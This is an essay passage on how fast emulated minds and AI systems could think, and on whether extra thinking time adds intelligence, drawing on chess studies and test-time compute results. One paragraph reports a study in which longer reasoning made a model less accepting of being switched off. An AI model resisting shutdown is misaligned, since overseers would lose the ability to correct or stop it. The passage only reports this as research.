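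Hanson expects the efficiency problem to go away because he assumes that emulations will run on "reversible" hardware, which recovers most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. He assumes they will then use much less energy than brains do at the same speed. Even so, he expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of their cities. Reversible circuits save the most energy when they switch slowly, so running at a very high k would lose some of the saving.

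### The speed of light

Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool, but its signals then have further to travel. Hanson's figure of a million assumed a machine as big as a brain. For the brain's fastest fibres, which carry signals at 120 metres per second, the limit on a larger machine is roughly

k ≈ 1.25 million × (length of brain ÷ length of machine).

If the brain is 15 centimetres long, a machine 15 metres across could run at about 12,500 times real time before its longest connections became too slow to match the brain's at that speed. A machine 150 metres across could reach about 1,250 times. Engineers could raise this limit by placing parts that communicate often close together, and the limit is less strict for the many brain fibres that are much slower than 120 metres per second. But spreading the machine out to solve the heat problem would still reduce its maximum speed.

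The speed of light also limits how far a fast mind can be from anyone it talks to. Hanson estimates that emulations at k = 1,000 could meet comfortably in virtual reality if they were within 15 kilometres of each other, because the signal delay would be shorter than their reaction times. The other figures in this table follow from the speed of light and the definition of k.

| Speed-up factor (k) | Distance light covers in one subjective second | Comfortable distance for a meeting | Subjective wait for a signal to the far side of the Earth and back |
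|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 km | 1,500 km | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 300 km | 15 km | 2 minutes 13 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 300 m | 15 m | 37 hours |

The last column assumes that the signal follows the Earth's surface at the full speed of light and that the recipient replies immediately. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, so at k = 1,000,000 the subjective wait would be more than two days.

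### Clock speeds and language models

In his post, Erdil argues against the claim that present AI systems think many orders of magnitude faster than people because their chips have such high clock speeds. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, a typical large model works through about 100 layers in order, with at least two matrix multiplications in each. On an A100, a multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. Two hundred of them take 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million clock cycles, so the model can write at most 50 tokens per second. The chip can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but this doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

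An engineer who works on AI chips replied that this delay comes from sharing hardware. A manufacturer could build a separate multiplying unit for each connection in the network instead of reusing the same circuits for every layer. For a model with 175 billion connections, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an Nvidia H100 processor, and the engineer thought the hardware could run the model about a million times faster than a brain.

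Erdil answered that the speed of light limits the speedup. A system with 10¹⁵ such units, closer to the scale of a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. A signal can cross a kilometre at most 300,000 times per second, which is only 300 times the brain's rate if the brain "ticks" 1,000 times per second, as the engineer had assumed. The engineer pointed out that the system would consist of thousands of chips, each with its own fast clock, so only messages between distant regions would slow down. Erdil replied that a token would still have to wait for those messages.

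Both are partly right. Dedicated hardware would remove much of the waiting that Erdil describes, so his figure of 50 tokens per second doesn't limit future machines. His point about distance still applies to anything as large as a brain-scale network. Another commenter argued that future AI systems will do the whole job of a startup founder, apart from waiting for other people, at least 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which is a much smaller claim and doesn't depend on clock speeds.

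Erdil's figure dates from January 2024, and chips that keep more of their memory close to the processor now produce text much faster. But tokens per second do not measure subjective time, however fast the model runs. Erdil takes 50 tokens per second to be about 20 words per second. That gives the model k = 20 compared with a person typing one word per second, k = 8 compared with someone speaking at 150 words per minute, and k = 5 compared with someone reading silently at 240 words per minute. We can't tell from the model which comparison is correct, because people also think without producing any words.

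For an emulation, k has a clear meaning because the emulation's states correspond to states of a brain that took a known time to go through them. A language model's states don't correspond to brain states in this way. The amount of work behind each token also differs between models. GPT-3.5 wrote faster than GPT-4 but was worse at hard problems, and a program that picked words at random would be faster than either. One can still time a model and a person on the same task, but the ratio of their times will vary by task.

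### Which speeds have support

Experiments support k = 0.01 for a crude model of a whole human brain and k = 22.7 for a square millimetre of cortex, a millionth of a brain. The analogue chips imitate neurons at 1,000 or 10,000 times their natural speed, but only in networks too small for us to learn much about a brain from them. The figure of k = 100 is a projection from trends in chip manufacturing, and it also applies only to the square millimetre of cortex.

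No human-scale machine has come close to k = 1,000, but neither heat nor the speed of light appears to rule it out. Hardware a hundred times more efficient would cut the estimated power from 2 gigawatts to 20 megawatts and would still be far less efficient than a brain. Signals could also travel fast enough in a machine almost 190 metres across. Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 therefore seems possible, although he chose it mostly for economic reasons.

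A millionfold speedup is better thought of as an upper limit. It would require circuits nearly as fast as the fastest known, in a machine about as compact as a brain. Even if that machine matched the brain's energy efficiency, it would give off about ten times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a desktop processor.

All of these estimates would fall if simple model neurons left out too much. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. If each neuron took a thousand times as much computation, the same machine would run the mind at a thousandth of the speed, and k = 1,000 would drop to real time.

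## Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

Suppose an emulation of a chemist runs at k = 1,000. In one outside day, it does work that would take the chemist 2.7 years. Some people would call the emulation superintelligent. Others would say it is exactly as intelligent as the chemist, only faster.

Chalmers stipulates that speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent. He calls a method of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent minds. Ordinary reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because once a copy is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, and by his stipulation neither does making it faster.

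The stipulation does not fit well with his decision to judge intelligence by behaviour alone, because when an answer arrives is part of behaviour. A chemist who solves a problem today behaves differently from one who solves it in three years, so he needs a separate decision to leave speed out.

Bostrom (1998), by contrast, defined a superintelligence in *FAQ: superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and he called a human-like brain running faster a "weak" superintelligence. A "strong" one would also be qualitatively better. Vinge had already made this distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he called fast thinking "weak superhumanity".

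### Vinge's dog

Vinge argues for the distinction by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expects the answer to be no. He adds that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first, but then much of the improvement would come from the rewiring. Bostrom used the same example to suggest that if no speed-up can make a dog's brain equivalent to a person's, perhaps no speed-up can make a person's brain equivalent to a strong superintelligence.

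In a mailing-list post, *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, Brent Allsop (1998) objected that the molecules in the primordial soup were less intelligent than any dog, yet they produced dogs and people. So something very stupid can produce something clever, given enough time. But evolution did this by changing the creatures themselves, as offspring differed from their parents and the more successful variants spread. A dog's mind that only runs faster contains no such process, so it can learn but will still have a dog's brain.

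Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variant out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge sometimes writes as if this speed were what separates people from animals, but it came from a new ability to imagine what would happen, not from quicker neurons.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a dog can't write down what it learned last year, follow written instructions or explain a discovery to another dog. People can do all of these, so extra centuries would probably help a person much more than a dog, though it is hard to say how much more.

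### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, takes a more abstract approach. He considers an agent, which observes and acts, and an environment, which responds, and asks what happens when either speeds up. He does this in words, but a ratio makes the cases easier to compare. If the agent runs at a times its usual speed and the environment at e times its own, then

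thought per observation ∝ a/e,  observations per unit of thought ∝ e/a.

If both speed up equally, a/e stays at 1. This is the matched environment, and nothing changes for the mind inside it.

If only the environment speeds up, the effect on the agent is the same as if the agent had slowed down. Hutter gives the example of an office worker whose colleagues respond very slowly. If the colleagues became faster, the worker would get more done, despite now being slower relative to them. The agent receives more information for each action and can make better-informed decisions if it has enough computing power left to process that information. Hutter expects this benefit to be limited, because even an agent with instant access to all the information in the world could usefully search through only so much of it.

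If only the agent speeds up, as with a mind alone, it gets less information per thought and can think longer about each observation. While the chemist's emulation waits an hour for a reaction to finish, it has six subjective weeks to think about the previous result. It might notice a flaw in the experiment on the first day, but by the fifth week it has probably learned all it can from the same ten numbers. Hutter thinks the extra reflection should lead to better decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what an agent can do with limited information.

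Whether the agent has improved also depends on whose clock is used to measure its performance. The table restates Hutter's results and follows him where he treats a faster environment as a slower agent.

| Performance per unit of | If the agent speeds up | If the environment speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Outside time | Better-reasoned decisions | Better-informed decisions |
| The agent's own time | Better reasoned, less informed | Better informed, less reasoned |
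| The environment's time | More intelligent decisions | Less intelligent decisions |

A laboratory that times the chemist's emulation by an ordinary clock will see an improvement, but the improvement may seem smaller to the emulation, because each hour of work it experiences now brings in a thousandth of the new data that an hour used to.

Hutter adds that more computation helps only if the agent's methods use it well. Many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. With unlimited time, some of them would reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems, but on more realistic problems, especially ones that involve learning, they stop improving before they reach it. He concludes that it is hard to separate speed from intelligence clearly. The effect of a speed-up therefore depends on the task and on where the mind's methods stop improving.

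### Tic-tac-toe and chess

Hutter uses two games to show what a ceiling on intelligence would mean. In a world where the only activity is tic-tac-toe, some strategies are perfect, and no one can behave more intelligently than a player who follows one. The players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders. A person who studied one order every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish in six weeks, and an emulation at k = 1,000 would finish in about an hour. Both would then play perfectly, and more speed would not improve their play.

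Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and pick the move with the best result against the best replies. Hutter considers this infeasible in our universe, although he allows in an aside that there might be enough matter to build such a player. A human-like mind would never finish, so it could always use more time.

How much the time helps depends on how the mind searches. If it considers b moves in every position, then looking d moves ahead means examining about bᵈ positions. A speed-up of k therefore lets it look further ahead by

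log k / log b

moves, counting each player's moves separately. A position in chess typically offers about 35 legal moves. A player who considers all of them would gain only two moves of foresight at k = 1,000 and four at k = 1,000,000. A stronger player who can see at a glance that only three moves are worth considering would gain about six at k = 1,000. In this simple model, speed raises k and better judgement lowers b, so the same speed-up is worth more to a player who is already good.

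The games also show why phrases like "a thousand times more intelligent" mean little by themselves. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards that of a perfect player, which he sets at 1. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 is tiny on this scale, but on another scale, 1/(1 − I), it is a rise from 100 to 1,000, and the score grows without limit as the program approaches perfect play. Chalmers also notes that an intelligence explosion on one scale may disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one. "A thousand times faster" doesn't have this problem, because everyone agrees on how to measure time.

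### Can time make up for ability?

A mathematical argument suggests that it can. Bostrom (1997) points out in *Genius dogs* that anyone of normal intelligence could carry out any computation, one simple step at a time, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. If a superintelligence's thinking is a computation, a person could work through it by hand, and a large enough k would provide the time. In the thread where Allsop raised his objection, Bostrom gave this as a reason to doubt that the line between weak and strong superintelligence is clear-cut.

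*Genius dogs* illustrates the idea with a joke recipe for running the program of a genius on twenty poodles. Trainers teach the dogs to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, so that each push completes one step of a computation. They then upload the dogs and run them at high speed. The instructions are on a tape, so the dogs needn't remember them. The most common response counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock.

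In *Re: Genius dogs*, Yudkowsky (1997) answered that the program would be superintelligent whether a human, a dog or a computer carried out the steps. He is surely right about the poodles, which would understand none of it. His objection also covers a person who follows instructions without understanding their purpose. He thought that whether a sped-up human brain would be a superintelligence depended on the definition. It would be one if intelligence meant the number of calculations per second, but not by his own definition of "smartness".

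Working by hand would also be very slow. Hutter cites estimates that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetical operations per second. Even on the lower estimate, an emulation at k = 1,000,000 doing one operation every ten subjective seconds would need about 317 outside years to work through one second of another human-like mind's thought. It would be more sensible for the emulation to write the program and let a computer run it.

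A faster mind would first need to know which program to write. Bostrom guessed that a universal intelligence algorithm might be simple enough for a person to memorize. Hutter's work lends this some support, because he defined a perfectly rational agent, AIXI, in a short formula. But no computer can run AIXI exactly, so the formula's shortness is little help to anyone who has to do the calculations.

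Several human limits might remain however much time the emulation had. Working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once, is the easiest to get around. Someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head can do it on paper. Paper is less help when the solution depends on how a large number of facts fit together. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs, which a mind could consider one by one, but about 10³⁰ possible groups. At one group per subjective second, even a mind at k = 1,000,000 would need millions of times the age of the universe to check them all, so it has to have some sense of which groups matter.

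Fixed concepts are a more serious obstacle. A mathematician who knew only fractions would never find one whose square is 2, however long they searched, because none exists. The solution was a new kind of number, which people eventually accepted. Human concepts are not completely fixed, then, though a dog's may be. There might still be ideas that no human brain could form, but nobody could give an example without forming the idea.

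Even a mind that keeps learning might run out of room. Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, "look more like a repeating tape loop than a person." At k = 1,000,000, this would take a day or two of outside time. He offered no evidence for the figure, and human lives are too short to test it. But an emulation's simulated brain does have a finite capacity unless someone enlarges it, so new memories would presumably have to replace old ones eventually.

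Extra time also doesn't help with errors the mind can't recognise. Bostrom's poodles can correct one another because they don't all get bored at the same moment. If each dog independently makes a mistake one time in ten, at least half of the twenty will be wrong at once in fewer than one in 100,000 steps. But if the trainers had taught them all the wrong response to a red light, the dogs would agree on the wrong answer every time. Similarly, an emulation that rechecks a proof will catch most of its slips but may accept the same false assumption on every reading. Consulting copies of itself wouldn't help much, since they would share the assumption. It would need a check that didn't depend on its own judgement, such as an experiment, a proof-checking program or a colleague with a different education.

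### Notes, tools and study

These limits look worst for a mind that only thinks. A person with a thousand years would presumably also study, invent better notation and write software. Chalmers suggests that a sophisticated enough environment could give a brain far greater capacities than it has alone. He and the philosopher Andy Clark call a mind that includes its tools an "extended mind". Vinge thought in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

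Yudkowsky's answer to the poodles raises a problem here, since the workstation may account for much of the result. But a chemist who writes a program to predict reactions contributes more than a poodle pushing a paw, because the chemist chose the problem, understands the method and can tell when an answer looks wrong. Study is an even clearer case, because it changes the brain. Someone who has learned calculus can treat what used to be a page of separate steps as one idea, which leaves more working memory for the rest of the problem.

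After a few subjective centuries of this, the emulation would think differently from the original chemist, as well as faster. Chalmers's stipulation, which covers only increases in speed "with no other relevant changes", would then no longer apply. The improvement would have come from learning, and a slow emulation with the same tools, teachers and lifespan could have made it too, only much later.

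Hutter suggests using slow playback to picture the difference between speed and intelligence. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it, they could record a fast virtual world, play the recording in slow motion and understand it. He thinks people are probably not that close, but the test still suits an emulation. A slowed-down recording of its first year would show an ordinary chemist at work. By its fifth century, a viewer would be as lost as a medieval scholar in a modern laboratory, but could in principle catch up by studying what the emulation had studied, unlike a dog watching a recording of people, which couldn't catch up at any playback speed.

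### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described two other forms of superintelligence besides speed superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds working together, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The guide compares the three forms to ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

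Faster thinking and better thinking can both solve hard problems sooner, but they differ in how much they help with each task. A higher k shortens every task by the same factor, so a task that would take forever still does. A better way of thinking may make a previously impossible problem solvable in a few minutes without speeding up simple sums at all.

The line between speed and collective intelligence depends more on the task. One person at k = 10 finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time, while ten people searching separately finish only a little sooner than one person at normal speed. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, and at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the work or hold meetings. The most likely exception is a task that benefits from a group's different knowledge and approaches. The guide's answer, that a single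 mind could try different approaches in turn, seems too optimistic, because it is hard to adopt a different outlook on purpose and even harder to notice which of one's assumptions need replacing.

Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each can do for itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could do the research needed to design a more intelligent one. Chalmers similarly suggests that emulations running on faster hardware or in large clusters might produce minds of greater than human intelligence much sooner than people could. This is consistent with his stipulation, because designing a more intelligent mind doesn't make the designer more intelligent.

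The argument about indirect reach assumes that the fast mind can already do the right kind of research. A dog's mind can't, so its indirect reach stays small at any speed. The assumption is plausible for people, but it depends on what human-level research can eventually achieve, which a higher k doesn't change.

Readers of the guide also disagreed about the extent to which more research leads to more discoveries. One used four lists of major advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. His analysis was informal, so the figures deserve some caution. He blamed the way science is organised, because researchers can't keep up with one another's work. Others thought that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who works on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the simple early experiments had given way to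 "insanely hard" ones. A single fast mind would avoid many of these organisational problems, but its research would still get harder as it went on.

### Three ways of keeping score

Much of the disagreement comes from defining success differently. Let p(t) be the chance that a mind solves a given problem within t hours of its own thinking. If the mind runs k times faster than real time and has D hours of outside time, its chance is p(kD), which rises with k as long as more thinking helps. With no time limit, its chance is the value at which p levels off, regardless of k. A third measure is output per outside hour, which for routine work is proportional to k.

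The table gives an invented example in which a routine problem takes ten minutes of thought and the chance of solving a hard problem is p(t) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/10)), which levels off at 60 per cent.

| Measure of success | k = 1 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the hard problem in one outside hour | 6% | 60% |
| Chance of solving it with no time limit | 60% | 60% |
| Routine problems solved per outside hour | 6 | 6,000 |

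On the first measure, the fast mind is far more intelligent, though raising k from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would add nothing. On the second, it is no more intelligent. The third gives the largest ratio but leaves out problems the mind can't solve. The dispute over notes, tools and study is about whether they could raise the 60 per cent, and whether anything would stop them from raising it to 100.

Hutter's preferred definition of intelligence leaves time out. He and Shane Legg define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

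Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is how well the agent can expect to do in each, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for each action. An emulation that gives the same answers as the original person therefore gets the same score at any k.

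But an emulation at k = 1,000 could use its speed to think longer instead of answering sooner. Asked for a reply within an hour, it could spend six weeks of its own time on the question and give a better answer. By Hutter and Legg's measure, it would then be a different agent, because it responds differently to the same situation. Any improvement in its answers from the extra thinking would raise its score, though speed in itself would not.

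## What does extra thinking time buy people and machines?

The benefit to an emulation of thinking for six weeks instead of an hour depends on p(t), its chance of success after t hours. Nobody can measure this curve for an emulation, but researchers have measured parts of the equivalent curves for chess players, who may have seconds or many minutes for a move, and for language models, which can answer at once or work through millions of tokens first.

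### Fast and slow chess

Chess is a useful test because, as in Hutter's example, a human-like player never runs out of moves to examine. Players find moves by recognising familiar patterns, which takes a moment, and by searching ahead through moves and likely replies, which takes much longer. Extra time should mainly help the search.

It isn't obvious whether extra thinking time favours the stronger or the weaker chess player. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) considers blitz chess, in which a player has five minutes for the whole game. Burns reasoned that reducing the time for search should narrow the differences in performance between players, though less so among the strongest. More time would then widen those differences. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) tests a different hypothesis, that strong players depend more on recognition than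 weak players do. If so, extra time should help the weaker player more.

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined a top grandmaster's results when he played about six other grandmasters at once. He had roughly a sixth of the time for each game, so his opponents were in effect thinking at k = 6 relative to him. His results still matched a rating only slightly below his usual one, so a sixfold advantage in time did not come close to making his opponents his equals. This is one exceptional player, though, and k = 6 is small next to k = 1,000.

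Gobet and Simon credited his recognition of patterns. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used the errors that grandmasters made in rapid and blindfold games to argue that search matters more than this account allows. Gobet replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that their data support a theory in which players recognise patterns and search selectively. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because good recognition also makes search more productive.

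Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) ran a much larger test in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, using about 200 million amateur games played online. They studied positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these positions, so there is no doubt about which moves are blunders. A blunder turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The games contained 24.6 million decisions in these positions, and the researchers concentrated on games that gave each player three minutes.

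Extra time helped the higher-rated players relatively more. As an invented example, suppose more time cuts a strong player's blunder rate from 10 to 5 per cent and a weak player's from 30 to 24 per cent. The gap between them narrows from 20 to 19 percentage points, but the weak player goes from blundering three times as often as the strong one to nearly five times as often.

The difficulty of a chess position, judged by measures such as the share of legal moves that were blunders, predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time available. These findings come from players thinking for a few seconds about simple endgames, and might not hold for someone with hours to spend on a hard position.

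How long people choose to think is also a risky measure of what extra time is worth. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that strong players in online blitz games think longest when the best moves are almost equally good, differing by about a tenth of a pawn, and move quickly when one move is clearly best. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares 106,391 moves with a chess engine's evaluations. Players with more time left on the clock tended to play better, but the moves they spent longest on were slightly worse, probably because hard positions take longer and also produce more mistakes. Moves also got slightly worse as the game went on, possibly because of fatigue.

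Time limits on ability tests cause a similar problem because they can hide differences in ability. Suppose two people take a 40-question test that gets steadily harder, and each answers one question a minute. The first can solve questions 1 to 24 and the second questions 1 to 36. In 20 minutes both score 20. With no limit they score 24 and 36, so the abler person gains 16 points and the other gains 4. If the second person worked at half the pace, they would score only 10 in 20 minutes and rank below the first. An emulation taking the timed test at k = 1,000 effectively has no time limit, so a fast copy of the first person would finish almost at once and score 24.

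### Letting a model think longer

A language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, normally stop changing when training ends. The computing it does afterwards to answer a question is called test-time compute. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as using more test-time compute while the parameters stay frozen. This is about as close as anyone can get to giving a fixed mind more time.

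*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use extra thinking time: a model can reason for longer before it answers, revise its answer in steps, or produce many independent answers from which some procedure chooses. An emulation with more time could do the first two by itself, but the third is more like running several copies of it.

*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of repeated attempts, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The survey found no general law that covers every method. *s1* (2025) tested longer reasoning and reports a score of 57 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems with about 7,300 tokens of thought. The gains from its methods eventually levelled off, or the methods ran into other limits, such as how much text the model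 could consider at once.

The most thorough recent test is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual on five sets of tasks. Each model could submit repeated answers, but was told whether each one was right in only half the runs. The table gives the average gain over the usual token limit. The last column is calculated by assuming that each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same amount.

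| Test | Token limit, usual and extended | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
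| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The models seem to gain little on TerminalBench only because the limit there rose by just over a third, and all six were still improving when they reached it. On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, which more thinking would not supply, but the marking or the set-up could also be responsible.

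On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while most of the later ones kept improving. This resembles the chess result in that the more capable minds gained more from extra time. But the test used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems. The gain also varied widely between models.

When nobody told the models whether they were right, between 92 and 100 per cent of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. This is a small-scale version of Vinge's repeating tape loop. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the longer limit added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

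The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first answer or only the last, success rates fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A person with six weeks to reconsider could make the same mistake.

### One long run or ten short ones

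A model can use the same number of tokens in one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten independent runs, each a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short runs solved 61 per cent of tasks and the long run solved 42 per cent. On FrontierMath, the short runs solved 65.3 per cent and the long run 62.5 per cent, though three of the newer models did better with one long run.

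Ten short runs overtook the one long run on Humanity's Last Exam once the total passed about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 per short run. On FrontierMath, this took at least 9 million tokens, or 900,000 per short run. Some problems apparently need a long stretch of unbroken work before an attempt has much chance of success. On such a problem, one mind at k = 10 would do better by a deadline than ten equally able minds working separately at k = 1.

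More attempts only help if each has some chance of success. If that chance is q and the attempts are independent, at least one of n succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a probability q = 0.1 of success, ten independent attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one right answer, but if q = 0 they give no chance at all. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy when the answer is a computer program that can be tested and hard when it is a long proof in ordinary prose. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that systems combining several models had sometimes run up almost $1,000 in charges on a problem and still got it wrong.

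### When longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In the simplest, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by some irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when the researchers asked it to reason for longer. In its written reasoning, it considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

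In one version of this test, with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's score fell from 70 to 30 per cent. But the researchers did not set how long the model reasoned, and they compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. As with the chess players, it may have reasoned longest on the questions it was already likely to get wrong. When the researchers did set the amount of reasoning, the score did not fall this way, so the fall is weak evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors.

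Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. Showing it a few students with their real grades largely corrected this. Extra thought made the predictions worse here, whereas Hutter expected it only to stop helping when information is limited.

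Longer reasoning also changed some answers to questions about the models themselves. When asked whether it minded being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60 per cent of the time with little reasoning and 47 per cent with more. OpenAI's o3 went slightly the other way, from 72 to 76 per cent. An emulation that thinks about a decision for six weeks might likewise reach a different view than it would have on the spot, though not necessarily a better one.

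Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to produce failures, and results differed a good deal between models. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy. The results show that more thinking can make models less accurate, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Most of these tests use questions with known answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom instead used 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, nearly all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them as the most interesting and difficult that remained, each important enough that solving it would merit a paper in a leading journal. The model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a convincing but wrong proof could not pass.

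Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra retry many of the problems, often with more money. It solved five in all.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
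| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every attempt at problems 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300, so neither more attempts nor longer runs were necessary. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so further attempts of the original length might never have solved them. Longer runs didn't always solve them either, since some attempts at each of the three failed.

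An accident in the first run helps to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of more attempts. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued until they had spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only solutions that cost less than $300 at the true prices, but in one of the longer attempts the model also disproved problem 1, for $405. Nearly doubling the budget of a single attempt therefore raised the number solved from two to three. The software gave the model the wrong balance during the attempts, so the model might have paced itself differently with the correct one.

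Further spending produced fewer solutions per dollar. The first run cost about $20,000 and all the attempts together more than $220,000, so eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. Another 172 attempts, spread over 56 of the remaining problems, produced none. That is about three attempts per problem, too few to rule out later success. A problem that the model could solve one time in three would remain unsolved after three independent attempts about 30 per cent of the time.

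The need for a Lean proof may also have hidden some successes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier Erdős problem for which an OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the 18-page version could cite. A model might find the right argument and then use up its budget translating it into Lean.

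Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. At least a dozen of the 17 were problems that GPT-6 Astra had not solved in these tests. We can't tell from the count alone whether a better model, more computing or human help made the difference.

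A model may also solve different problems each time it attempts the same set. In an older test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. A score from one run therefore understates how many problems a model can sometimes solve, even if it accurately reflects the model's average.

### Six weeks instead of an hour

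The chess results come from human minds, the kind an emulation would have, but they cover only very short spans of time. The language model results range from tens of thousands of tokens to millions, but language models work differently from human minds. Token counts also can't be converted into subjective hours, especially since McFadyen and colleagues counted the text a model reads back as well as the text it writes. Nobody has run a controlled experiment comparing a person who works on a problem for an hour with an equally able person who works on it for six weeks.

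Both kinds of evidence also leave out most learning. No one becomes a much stronger player during a three-minute game, and a language model's parameters stay the same however long it reasons. An emulation could study during its six weeks, so its p(t) might keep rising after a frozen model's curve had levelled off.

On the other hand, the emulation would get tired and forget things. An outside hour at k = 1,000 contains about 42 subjective nights, and the emulation would need to sleep through them unless its makers changed how it worked. Programmers could save a copy of it when it was fresh and return to that state whenever it got tired, but it would then lose everything it had worked out since, apart from its notes. Language models already have a mild form of this trade-off. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, when a run grew too long for the model to handle, the model replaced the earlier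 part with its own summary and lost anything the summary left out.

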